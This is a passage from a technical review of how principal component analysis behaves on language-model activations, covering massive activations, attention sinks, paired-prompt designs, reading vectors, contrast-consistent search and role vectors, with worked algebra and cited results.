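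These results are encouraging for PCA but limited. Ziyin and colleagues centred the activations and gradients and rescaled them to length 1, because the alignment was strongest that way. They suspect that without these steps, rare outliers, perhaps massive activations, disturb the balance. The theory covers only fully connected layers at the end of training.

Lampinen and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with a simple ranking by importance. The hard feature had less variance, yet a smaller change along its direction flipped the answer, so low variance doesn't make a direction safe to ignore. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, since a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change and flipping an answer takes a large one.

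Neural collapse is also unlikely to predict the leading components of large language models' activations. If each possible next token is a class, the classes have very unequal frequencies. The training error can't reach zero, because the same context can often continue in several ways. Arranging C class means at equal angles requires C − 1 dimensions, but vocabularies usually contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, and an activation in Gemma 3 4B has only 2,560 dimensions.

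### Agreement with human judgements

The features that matter most for the training loss are not necessarily the ones people consider important. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, tested how the choice of training labels affects a network's agreement with human similarity judgements. They created broad classes by splitting images at the median of each leading principal component of a pretrained network. One component gives two classes, two give four, and so on up to 64. They trained networks from scratch on these classes and compared them with networks trained on the usual 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

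Mehta and Bonner compared networks with human data from about 4.7 million trials, in which people picked the odd one out of three images. The images covered 1,854 kinds of object. They computed the dissimilarity between every pair of objects, in each network and in the human data, and correlated the two sets of values. Networks trained on as few as eight broad classes agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network did.

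Mehta and Bonner compared a network trained on 64 broad classes with one trained on 1,000 classes, keeping between 1 and 50 of each network's leading components. From three components onwards, the 64-class network agreed with people better, and the gap persisted as they added more. If broad labels only discarded the finer dimensions of the 1,000-class network, the two scores should have converged when only the leading components were kept. They didn't, so the training labels changed which distinctions occupied those components. The test doesn't show whether the low-variance components of the 1,000-class network contain the distinctions missing from its leading ones, because Mehta and Bonner always kept components in order of variance.

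*A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) tested which directions in language model activations best predict brain activity while people listen to natural speech. A few tens of dimensions were enough for the best predictions, and they differed from the leading principal components. The paper notes that the small number may partly reflect how little signal such coarse brain recordings contain.

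## What fills the leading components of language models

In the middle layers of most language models, PC1 mostly reflects massive activations rather than the content of the text. These are values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, and they occur at a few tokens, usually including the first one in a passage. They occupy only a few coordinates but can account for more than 90% of the variance.

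### How massive activations arise

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found some activations up to 100,000 times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, these appeared in just two of the 4,096 coordinates, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. Their values stayed nearly the same whatever the input.

Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations to one or two early feed-forward blocks in Llama and Qwen models. These huge values then stay in the residual stream until a late block adds similar values of opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, the seventh layer adds them and the last two cancel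 them.

In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block responsible multiplies two linear functions of its input. For an affected coordinate k, its output is approximately

a_k (sᵀh)²,

where h is the token's normalised activation, s is a fixed unit vector, and a_k is a very large number. The affected coordinates share almost the same s. They therefore spike together and in nearly fixed ratios, and only for tokens whose activations point along s.

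The first token meets this condition because it can attend only to itself. Early attention blocks then apply the same linear map to it in every text, which turns it towards s. In each of seven models, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so the attention blocks there affect them in much the same way.

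Researchers still disagree about the details of how the spike arises. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trace it to a single early layer, but they give a larger role to the normalisation just before the feed-forward block. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that an earlier explanation from the same year holds for only a few models, and attributes the effect to one gating channel whose value triggers the spike. The important finding for PCA is that, after the spike appears, the token's activation has almost the same direction for every input and in all the middle layers, which Shi and colleagues illustrate with Qwen3-4B.

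### Attention sinks

The tokens with massive activations are often attention sinks, which draw a large share of attention regardless of their content. An attention head's weights add up to 1, so it must always attend to some token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes how a head can still leave the residual stream nearly unchanged by attending to a token from which it reads almost nothing.

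Massive activations make such a token easy for attention heads to find. Before each attention block, the network rescales every activation vector to a standard length. A few huge coordinates account for most of a spiking token's length, so rescaling shrinks its other coordinates almost to zero. All spiking tokens end up with nearly the same vector, and a head can learn to attend to it.

Attention sinks do not require massive activations, however. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed where the network normalises its vectors. In one variant, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, but their measure of attention sinks only fell from 46% to 42%, and the quality of predictions stayed about the same. But when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prevented massive activations in an already trained model, Llama-3-8B, the sinks disappeared too. Presumably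 a network trained with massive activations relies on them to create sinks, whereas one trained without them learns another way.

### Why a few tokens determine PC1

Tokens with massive activations behave like a rare class whose mean is extremely far away. Let π be their share of the tokens, δ the difference between their mean and the mean of ordinary tokens, and T the total variance of ordinary tokens over all d directions. Suppose that π is 1% and |δ|² = 10,000T, so that the spiking tokens are about 100 times as far out as a typical ordinary token. The between-class variance is then

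b = 0.01 × 0.99 × 10,000T = 99T.

If the spiking tokens vary little among themselves, PC1 points within 6° of δ and holds about 99% of the variance. No concept that distinguishes ordinary tokens can account for as much, because its variance is part of T.

Centring doesn't prevent this, since subtracting the mean only removes what all the tokens have in common. For uncentred activations, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compare the squared length M of one massive activation with the sum R of the squared lengths of all the other activations in the passage. The direction of the massive activation accounts for at least M of the total M + R, so the leading direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total.

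They also tested the cause directly in Llama-3-8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that the tokenizer places before the text. The length of this token's activation vector then stayed within a factor of two of the lengths for other tokens, and the variance no longer collapsed onto one direction.

### PC1's share by model and layer

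Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance in the middle layer of ten language models, using text from Wikipedia. It ranged from 70% in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. They then excluded certain tokens and recomputed the components. For passages of up to 128 tokens, PC1 held the following shares:

| Model | All tokens | Without first position | Without special tokens either |
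|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning-of-sequence token | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no beginning-of-sequence token | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Dropping the first position solves the problem in GPT-2 and in Llama-3.1-8B with its default settings. It hardly helps in Qwen-2.5-7B or the Pythia models, where massive activations evidently also occur later in the passage. Llama-3.1-8B behaves the same way if the tokenizer doesn't add its marker. In Gemma-2-2B, the marker itself causes most of the effect. Removing array position zero left many of these markers in, probably because padding had moved them to other positions.

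PC1's share of the variance also changes with depth. In Pythia-160M, it rises from 5% at the embedding to 10%, 21% and 59% after the first three layers and 93% after the fourth. It stays above 90% through the eighth layer, falls to 45% after the eleventh, and is 64% after the twelfth and last. Final normalisation reduces it to 6%, because rescaling removes most of the difference in length between the tokens' activation vectors. In three untrained copies of the network, PC1's share was about 4% to 5% at every depth, so the high share in the trained network comes from training rather than from the architecture or text alone.

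Massive activations also occur in image models. In DINOv2-base, a vision transformer, PC1 accounted for 96% of the variance among image patches. PC1 accounted for 4% in a version trained with registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store intermediate results.

### Token position, word frequency and text format

A massive activation mostly indicates where a token is in the passage. Across eight models, Delisle and Tan found that a linear prediction from the PC1 score explained 17% to 26% of the variance in the logarithm of token position. Some random directions predicted position about as well, because even a slight overlap with PC1 picks up the huge values. Random directions at right angles to PC1 did much worse.

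Activations with PC1 removed still predicted 68% to 95% of the variance in log position. Position can therefore affect later components too, but these figures do not measure how much of the activation variance position causes.

The evidence on word frequency is mixed. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, the size of the PC1 score had a rank correlation of about 0.55 with token frequency, except at the first position, where the correlation was −0.62. But in a linear regression, PC1 explained almost none of the variance in log frequency, in this or any other model. Both results can hold because a few extreme scores can dominate a regression but not a rank correlation. The full activations explained more than 90% of the variance in log frequency, nearly all of it from directions other than PC1. So frequency is easy to read from the activations, but it isn't what gives PC1 its variance.

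In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 score had a correlation above 0.999 with the length of the activation vector, even among tokens after the first. Lee found a similar result for Gemma 3 4B using only the last token of each prompt, so dropping first positions would not have removed the effect.

The share of variance in PC1 also depends on how long the passages are. Delisle and Tan ran Pythia-160M on passages of different lengths, joining short texts to make the longest ones. PC1 held 88% of the variance with 128-token passages, 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. The ratio of PC1's variance to the rest was 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49. It falls by a factor of about four each time the passages become four times longer, as we would expect if each passage contains a fixed number of massive activations. Two researchers who study the same layer on similar text could therefore report very different values for explained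 variance if their passages differ in length.

Wording and punctuation can dominate the leading components even without massive activations. Marks and Tegmark, for example, found a cluster of statements ending in "China". Removing massive activations exposes these weaker nuisances. Whether they or the concept dominate then depends, as usual, on b and τ².

### Corrections before PCA

Excluding the first position and the special tokens loses little if the concept appears elsewhere in the text. Excluding punctuation as well is riskier. Marks and Tegmark studied the truth of statements using activations at the final punctuation mark, so this filter would have removed all their data.

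Filtering activations by vector length doesn't require knowing where the massive ones are. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B-Base, Delisle and Tan removed every activation more than five times as long as the median. This excluded 0.8% of the activations and cut PC1's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of 10 and 20 times the median gave the same result in that layer, but in a late layer the cutoff of 20 removed nothing and PC1's share stayed at 75%. The filter is probably the best default, provided that someone checks which tokens it removes, because it also removes the examples of any concept that occurs mainly on long activations.

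**Rescaling each activation to length 1**, a correction Lee used, keeps every example but discards differences in length. It also changes the relative weight of examples. If two activations have equally large components along a concept direction, the activation that was longer ends up with the smaller component.

**Standardising each coordinate** means dividing it by its standard deviation, which gives every coordinate a variance of 1. If massive activations occupy two coordinates that spike together, they can then account for a component with a variance of about 2, out of a total variance of d. However, the spikes also determine the standard deviations of those coordinates. Suppose 1% of tokens have a value of 1,000 in one of them, while ordinary tokens vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The overall standard deviation is about 100, so standardising shrinks the ordinary variation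 to 0.01 and nearly erases any part of a concept in that coordinate. Coordinates with little variance gain weight, even if they contain only noise. The resulting components belong to the rescaled space, so a researcher must convert a component back before using it for steering.

When a nuisance dominates PC1, subtracting PC1 removes a fraction cos²φ of the concept's between-class variance, where φ is the angle between the nuisance and concept directions. The concept loses none of this variance at 90°, a quarter at 60° and three quarters at 30°.

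Removing PC1 seems to lose little information about some common concepts. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on activations averaged over a passage, for four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Removing PC1 changed the average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in each of eight models. With PC1 alone, the average accuracy was 38% to 40%, compared with about 35% for random guessing. The classifiers were trained with labels and could use every remaining direction, so the test shows that the information survived but not that it would appear in the new leading components.

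Removing a fixed number of components by habit is harder to justify. In Llama-3.1-8B, PC1 holds only 3% of the variance after a researcher drops the first position, and it could easily track the concept of interest. It is better to check what each component tracks before removing it. Some researchers instead remove components computed from neutral text.

### Variance and sensitivity

The effect of deleting a component depends on its variance and on the network's sensitivity to it. Suppose that moving an activation one unit along v changes some output, such as the score of the next token, by g. Deleting component v moves each activation by its score on v. If λ is the variance of those scores and g is the same for every example, the average squared change in the output is

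g²λ.

A direction with variance 100 and g = 0.1 therefore matters as much as one with variance 1 and g = 1.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, demonstrates the problem in GPT-2, where two of the 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the leading components and measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, so lower is better.

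| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Even with 99.9% of the variance retained, perplexity was three times its normal value. Salfati also reports that the model was about equally sensitive to small perturbations along each of the 768 components. Salfati concludes from this that importance is spread broadly, but that doesn't follow, because multiplying uniform sensitivity by concentrated variance gives concentrated importance.

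Massive activations are a better explanation. Delisle and Tan's figures for GPT-2 imply that most of the variance comes from first tokens, while perplexity depends mainly on the predictions at ordinary tokens. If the two leading dimensions mostly contain massive activations, the differences among ordinary tokens lie largely in the other 10% of the variance. Keeping 95% of the total variance then discards about half of that 10%, and keeping 99% discards about a tenth of it. Keeping 99.9% discards only about a hundredth, so something else must contribute to the damage. Errors may accumulate over several blocks, as Salfati observed when replacing successive blocks with linear approximations.

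A second comparison, in Mistral 7B, is weaker evidence. Salfati found that the 128 directions in a middle block that best predict the last block's output overlapped by 4% with the first 128 principal components. Two random sets of 128 directions in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3%, if overlap means the average squared cosine. Yet the predictive directions explained only 23% more of the last block's variance than the principal components did, so the components were still quite useful for prediction. Both experiments were small, with 8,192 tokens for fitting and 16 text samples for measuring perplexity.

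The GPT-2 result shows that explained variance is a poor measure of how much of a network's computation a projection preserves, but it shows much less about concepts. Predicting text requires many distinctions at once, and a projection that destroys most of them might still keep one, such as sentiment. Salfati did not test whether any particular concept survived in the eight dimensions or whether any component matched a concept.

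A component can also have a large effect on the output without representing anything about the text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 score with the average score, which raised perplexity from 13 to about 4,600. Doing the same to a random direction had almost no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing PC1 scores with the overall average raised perplexity from 13 to 100, but using the average for each token position didn't raise it at all. The model's predictions therefore depended on PC1 having the right value at each position, but that value did not have to depend on the words.

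## Paired prompts and averaged activations

Choosing suitable prompts can reduce much of the nuisance variation that researchers would otherwise have to filter or rescale after recording the activations. If two prompts differ only in whether they express a concept, subtracting one activation from the other cancels most of what they share, such as topic, length and token position. Averaging over many prompts shrinks whatever varies from prompt to prompt. Either method can move a concept from a low-ranking component to PC1, but neither removes a nuisance that always accompanies the concept. Centring, a routine step of PCA, can also remove the concept entirely from the paired differences.

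### Subtracting one prompt from its partner

Suppose a researcher writes n pairs of prompts. In pair i, xᵢ⁺ is the activation for the prompt with the concept and xᵢ⁻ the activation for the matched prompt without it. The paired difference is

Dᵢ = xᵢ⁺ − xᵢ⁻.

If the two prompts differ on average only in the concept, the mean of these differences is δ.

Let a nuisance have variance τ² among individual prompts, and let ρ be the correlation between its values in the two members of a pair. Its variance among the differences is then

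τ² + τ² − 2ρτ² = 2(1 − ρ)τ².

The concept contributes |δ|² to the average squared difference. Among individual prompts from two balanced classes it contributes only b = |δ|²/4. The ratio of signal to nuisance variance therefore rises from |δ|²/(4τ²) to |δ|²/(2(1 − ρ)τ²), an improvement by a factor of

2/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, the ratio increases by a factor of 20. Even with ρ = 0 it doubles, because the signal variance quadruples while the nuisance variance doubles.

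Take the earlier example with |δ| = 4, σ = 1 and a perpendicular nuisance with τ² = 24, which pushed the concept down to PC2. If the nuisance has a correlation of 0.9 within pairs and the background noise has none, the average squares along the two directions are:

| Input to PCA | Along δ | Along the nuisance | PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual prompts, centred | 5 | 25 | Nuisance |
| Paired differences, centred | 2 | 6.8 | Nuisance |
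| Paired differences, not centred | 18 | 6.8 | Concept |

For the concept to reach PC1 in the last case, ρ only has to exceed 2/3.

Pairing also reduces the number of prompts needed. With 200 individual prompts, d = 4,096, |δ| = 4σ and no nuisance, the spiked model predicts an alignment of 0 between PC1 and δ. Arranging 200 prompts as 100 pairs raises the alignment to 0.06 if the background noise is uncorrelated within pairs, and to 0.66 if the correlation is 0.9, so most of the benefit comes from close matching. Pairing examples at random, without regard to the concept, doesn't help, because the difference between two independent examples has covariance 2Σ, which has the same eigenvectors as Σ.

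### Centring can delete the concept

The paired differences have mean μ and covariance C. Standard PCA first subtracts μ, so it returns the eigenvectors of C. If the concept has the same effect in every pair, that effect is entirely in μ, and PCA discards it. When all the differences are identical, subtracting μ leaves only zeros.

PCA without centring uses the average of DᵢDᵢᵀ, which is

C + μμᵀ.

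Reversing the sign of each difference at random gives nearly the same result as skipping centring. The reversal doesn't change a difference's outer product, because (−Dᵢ)(−Dᵢ)ᵀ = DᵢDᵢᵀ, but the random signs bring the mean close to zero, so centring removes almost nothing. This is useful when the software always centres the data.

Centred PCA can still find the concept if the concept's effect varies in size across pairs. Suppose Dᵢ = aᵢδ plus noise, where aᵢ averages 1 and has standard deviation s. Then C contains the term s²δδᵀ. In the example above, the concept ranks above the nuisance after centring only if 16s² exceeds 4.8, which requires s to be above about 0.55. This could happen when some pairs express the concept strongly and others barely do. A researcher who centres by accident might therefore get a good direction from some datasets but not others.

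EasySteer, a toolkit for steering language models (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), offers both versions. "Center PCA" subtracts each pair's midpoint from both of its members, leaving Dᵢ/2 and −Dᵢ/2. These average zero, so centring them again changes nothing, and the method keeps μ despite its name. "Diff PCA" applies PCA directly to the differences, and loses μ if the PCA routine centres its input, as most do. Both methods then use the labels to choose the component's sign, so that it points towards the examples with the concept.

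A researcher with labelled pairs could instead use μ, which equals the difference of means. Xu and colleagues found that, in multiple-choice tests of truthfulness, steering with a PCA direction did better than the difference of means in one model and slightly worse in another.

### What else differs within the pairs

The factor 2/(1 − ρ) applies to nuisances that vary at random. If the prompts with the concept are also consistently longer, more formal or more emphatic, that difference is part of μ. Suppose it amounts to ηw on average, where w is a unit vector perpendicular to δ. Then

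μ = δ + ηw,

and the alignment of μ with δ is |δ|²/(|δ|² + η²). When the two effects are equally large, this is 0.5, and more pairs written in the same way will not improve it. PCA on these pairs might even give a very clean result, with one component far above the rest, since a direction that mixes honesty and formality is just as consistent as one for honesty alone.

One remedy is to reverse the nuisance in half of the pairs, for example by making the prompt with the concept longer in half of them and shorter in the rest. The average length difference is then zero, so length does not affect the difference of means. This helps less with PCA, which squares the differences and so removes their sign. The uncentred matrix contains δδᵀ + η²wwᵀ, so the nuisance still gets its own component, which comes first if η is larger than |δ|. Centring removes δ and leaves only the nuisance.

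### Word pairs for gender

This idea was in use before large language models. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) looked for gender in word embeddings, which assign each word one fixed vector. The 300-dimensional vectors came from a model trained on Google News. The study took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", subtracted one vector from the other in each pair, rescaled each difference to length 1 and applied PCA.

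PC1 explained most of the variance. Ten random unit vectors in 300 dimensions would give a much flatter result, with each component explaining roughly 7% to 14%. The study made this comparison, averaging over 1,000 random draws. A direction shared by all ten differences would be in their mean, so we would expect PC1 to dominate in a calculation that does not subtract the mean.

Combining pairs is useful because single pairs are unreliable. "Man" can also be an exclamation or a verb, and "grandfather" can mean exempting someone from a new regulation. To test individual pairs, the study used words that crowdworkers supplied. Some were gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and others had a stereotypical association, such as "sewing". Each pair classified a word by whether it was closer to the pair's female or male member. "She" and "he" classified 92% of the definitional words and 89%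 of the stereotypical ones correctly, while "Mary" and "John" classified 75% and 87% correctly.

These accuracies are good evidence that the pairs capture gender, but the pairs cannot separate definitional from stereotypical gender, because both differ consistently between "he" and "she". That suited the study's purpose of measuring stereotypes, but a researcher looking for grammatical gender alone would need different pairs. Ten pairs is a small sample, although the comparison with random vectors makes chance an unlikely explanation for the dominant component.

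### Reading vectors

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) brought paired differences and PCA to language models in *Representation Engineering*. To find a direction for honesty, for example, they give a model the same statement after instructing it to be honest and after instructing it to be dishonest. They record the activations at matching tokens, subtract one set from the other, reverse the sign of every second difference and take PC1, which they call a reading vector. The alternating signs prevent centring from removing the mean difference.

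Both prompts contain the same statement, so the effects of its topic and wording largely cancel, but the effects of the different instructions remain. A reading vector for honesty can therefore include the model's response to the word "dishonest" or its tendency to play the character the instruction describes, as well as anything it represents about honesty.

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, tested how well this method detects hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact, using Llama-3.1-8B. On one benchmark, it classified 77% of the examples correctly, compared with 92% to 93% for linear classifiers trained with labels on a single layer. When they applied the directions learned from question answering to more general text, the PCA method scored higher than both linear classifiers, at 80% compared with 79% and 71%. PC1 evidently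 captured some information about hallucination, but on the first task it missed much of what the activations contained.

### Pairs whose answers are unknown

The pairs so far require someone to know which member has the concept. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction for truth without that information. They took yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One version in each of these contrast pairs is true, but the method uses no labels showing which.

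The two versions differ in their last word as well as in truth. Let η now be the vector for the average effect of ending with "Yes" instead of "No", and let tᵢ be 1 if the correct answer to question i is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No". Subtracting the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation gives

Dᵢ = η + tᵢδ + noise,

where δ is the difference between true and false statements. The wording effect has the same sign in every pair, while the truth effect changes sign with the correct answer.

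Burns and colleagues subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". This has the same effect on the differences as centring them. It removes η entirely. If a share q of the questions has the answer "Yes", the covariance that remains contains

4q(1 − q)δδᵀ.

With balanced answers, this is all of δδᵀ. Centring preserves the truth signal here because the correct answer varies from question to question, which reverses the sign of δ as the random signs did in the previous method. Without centring, the wording effect would probably dominate. With 90% "Yes" answers, only 36% of the truth signal would remain after centring, and with 100% none would. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in all their datasets.

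Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a small classifier instead of using PCA. The classifier gives each version a probability of being true, and the two probabilities should add up to 1 and not both be near 0.5. As a simpler alternative, Burns and colleagues took PC1 of the differences and classified each question by the sign of its score.

They tested both on tasks such as sentiment, topic classification and common-sense reasoning, using ten datasets and six models. The averages leave out one model that had been trained on most of the datasets:

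| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2% |
| PC1 of the paired differences | 69.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

The first principal component reached 97% of the accuracy of contrast-consistent search (CCS). *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) reports the interpretation that contrast pairs and standard unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's accuracy, and that its consistency requirement may matter little.

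The algebra supports this. Let a and b be the scores of the centred "Yes" and "No" versions along a direction v. PCA looks for the direction that maximises

Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab].

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two versions' scores have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PC1 therefore already favours roughly what CCS trains for. The two-point difference might come from the consistency requirement or from a detail such as the decision threshold, which CCS learns and the PCA method always sets to zero.

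Logistic regression, which was trained with labels, scored more than twelve points higher than either PC1 or CCS, so the activations contained a good deal of information about the answers that the two unsupervised methods missed. The accuracies of PC1 and CCS are also slightly inflated. Neither method determines which side of its direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment scored higher on the test set.

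One result in favour of CCS is that it stayed accurate when the prompt was misleading. Burns and colleagues placed wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models, so this result comes from a single model.

### Distractors

The main objection to contrast pairs is that features other than truth can change sign within them. In one experiment from *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, each prompt also contained an irrelevant word, either "banana" or "shed", chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then tended to sort the questions by that word instead of by the correct answer.

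This is surprising at first, because both members of a pair contain the same irrelevant word, and subtraction should cancel it. Its direct effect does cancel. But a network can also represent a combination of two features, such as whether a prompt has "Yes" together with "banana" or "No" together with "shed". Let sᵢ be 1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed", and let κ be the effect of this combination. The difference becomes

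Dᵢ = η + tᵢδ + sᵢκ + noise.

Centring removes η. If the answers and the irrelevant words are balanced and independent, the covariance of the centred data is δδᵀ + κκᵀ. If δ and κ are also perpendicular, PC1 points along the longer of the two.

A completed statement is true when its last word, "Yes" or "No", matches the correct answer. The form of the data doesn't distinguish this from the combination with "banana". CCS has the same difficulty. A classifier that outputs 1 for "Yes" with "banana" and "No" with "shed", and 0 otherwise, gives the two versions of each question probabilities that add up to 1, with complete confidence. The paper proves more generally that arbitrary features satisfy the requirements of CCS.

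There are several replies, which weaken the objection without removing it.

The distractor was unusually clean because it had two values, appeared in every prompt and was independent of everything else. Natural text mostly has many weaker distractors, which do less harm than a single strong one. The failure also requires the network to represent the combination of the distractor and the answer, which may be of little use for most features. The experiment shows that the failure is possible, but how often it happens in ordinary data is an open question.

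*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) accepts the diagnosis and proposes a fix. Centring removes the most prominent difference between the two members of a pair, but the next most prominent may not be knowledge. The method therefore clusters the contrast pairs by their activations and normalises each cluster separately. If the clusters match the two irrelevant words, sᵢ is constant within each cluster, so sᵢκ becomes part of the cluster's mean and centring removes it. The correct answer still varies within each cluster, so δ remains.

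The repair depends on what the clusters capture. If they separated questions whose answer is "Yes" from those whose answer is "No", the same step would remove truth and keep the distractor. Clustering also can't help with a distractor that is too weak to form clusters but still stronger than truth.

The objection is most serious for the original goal of finding the knowledge encoded in a model when nobody can check the answers. It matters less to a researcher who only wants a direction for a known concept, because a few labelled examples are enough to show that PC1 follows the irrelevant word. For that researcher, the experiment mainly adds another feature that the prompts must keep constant across pairs. Even a feature that is identical within each pair can cause trouble if it changes how the network represents the difference between the two prompts.

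### Averaging over many prompts

Averaging can help when there are many classes and no natural pairs. Suppose a researcher has many classes, such as different tasks or characters, and averages the activations of m independent prompts for each one. The class means stay where they are, and the noise in each average has covariance Σ_W/m. The covariance across the averages is therefore about

S_B + Σ_W/m.

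With m = 100, every nuisance that varies within classes loses 99% of its variance, while the between-class variance is unchanged.

Averaging counteracts the disadvantage of having many classes. In the earlier example with ten classes, each between-class eigenvalue was 0.8. Averaging over 31 prompts per class is enough to reduce even a nuisance variance of τ² = 24 below that.

The calculation requires independent prompts. If all the prompts for one class follow the same template, their noise is correlated and averages out slowly. At a correlation of 0.3, 200 prompts reduce the noise only as much as about three independent ones would. A more reliable design uses the same m questions for every class. The average effect of the questions is then identical for all classes, and centring removes it even if m is small. Only effects specific to particular combinations of class and question remain,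 and their average shrinks as m grows.

Averaging cannot remove a nuisance variable that differs between classes. If one character always gives long answers and another always gives short ones, the difference in answer length is part of S_B.

Averaging also changes what explained variance means. PCA now runs on one point per class, and C points have at most C − 1 components. With two classes, PC1 always explains 100% of the variance, and even six averages of equal length in unrelated directions would give about 20% per component. A component that explains 90% of the variance among the averages might still explain very little of the variance among individual activations, where the nuisances have not been averaged out.

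### Task vectors on a line and on a curve

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) contains a particularly clean example, in which a transformer with two layers and 128 dimensions learned from sequences of number pairs. In each sequence, the second number of every pair exceeded the first by a fixed offset k, which the model had to infer. For instance, if the pairs are 5 and 9, 3 and 7, and 1 and 5, then k is 4, and the number after 2 should be 6.

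For each offset, the study computed what it called a task vector by averaging the output of the second layer's attention block over 200 sequences, at the position where the model makes its prediction. In PCA on the task vectors for 4, 8 or 16 offsets, PC1 explained more than 99.9% of the variance, and the task vectors lay along it in numerical order of offset.

PC1 was expected to relate to the offset, because only the offset differed systematically between the averages. The finding is that the network places the offsets along a straight line, when it could have given each one its own direction. Averaging doesn't explain this. If the sequences are independent, a residual variance below 0.1% after averaging over 200 of them implies that at least about four fifths of the variance in individual activations also lies along the line.

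The study then tested whether the network uses this line by replacing the task vector with a weighted mix of the vectors for the smallest and largest offsets. The model's predictions moved to the corresponding intermediate offset. The correct answer for that offset was nearly always among the model's top three predictions, and was usually the top one.

In a second task, one concept occupied two components. The model had to continue a path around a circle, and the tasks differed in the circle's radius, which ranged from 1 to 4. The first two components explained 97%, 96% and 94% of the variance in the task vectors when training used 16, 32 and 64 radii, respectively. Although the radius is a single number, the vectors followed a smooth curve in the plane of PC1 and PC2, ordered by radius. An analyst who assumed one concept per component would wrongly look for a second concept.

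These networks are very small and were trained only on the task, so the results show what averaging can reveal under ideal conditions. In a large language model, tasks are likely to differ by more than one number.

### Roles and the default Assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the same approach to the characters that chat models can play. For each of many roles, the study computed a role vector from the model's activations while the model answered a set of questions in character. The study then ran PCA across the role vectors in three models.

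PC1 roughly measured how much a role resembles the default Assistant, the character the model presents when nobody asks for another one. Roles such as generalist, consultant and analyst were at one end of PC1, as was the activation for the model's default answers.

The study also computed a direction without PCA by subtracting the mean role vector from the default Assistant's mean activation on the same questions. The cosine between this contrast vector and PC1 was above 0.60 at every layer of all three models and above 0.71 at each model's middle layer. Squaring these cosines gives alignments above 0.36 and 0.50.

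The agreement is informative because the two methods use different information. Centred PCA measures how the roles spread around their mean, regardless of where that mean lies, while the contrast vector is the difference between the default Assistant and that mean. The default need not differ from the mean along the direction in which the roles vary most, and two random directions in thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero.

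Still, a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of 45°, so PC1 and the contrast vector are far from interchangeable. PC1 may also include other differences between roles, such as how dramatic their language is. The study found that the contrast vector was associated with traits such as "transparent" and "grounded" at the Assistant's end and "enigmatic" and "dramatic" at the other. It recommends the contrast vector for work on other models, because PC1 is not guaranteed to match the Assistant in each of them. This seems the right use of PCA here. The components suggested that roles might differ mainly in their likeness to the Assistant, and the researchers could then define that direction explicitly.

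### A first component that is hard to interpret

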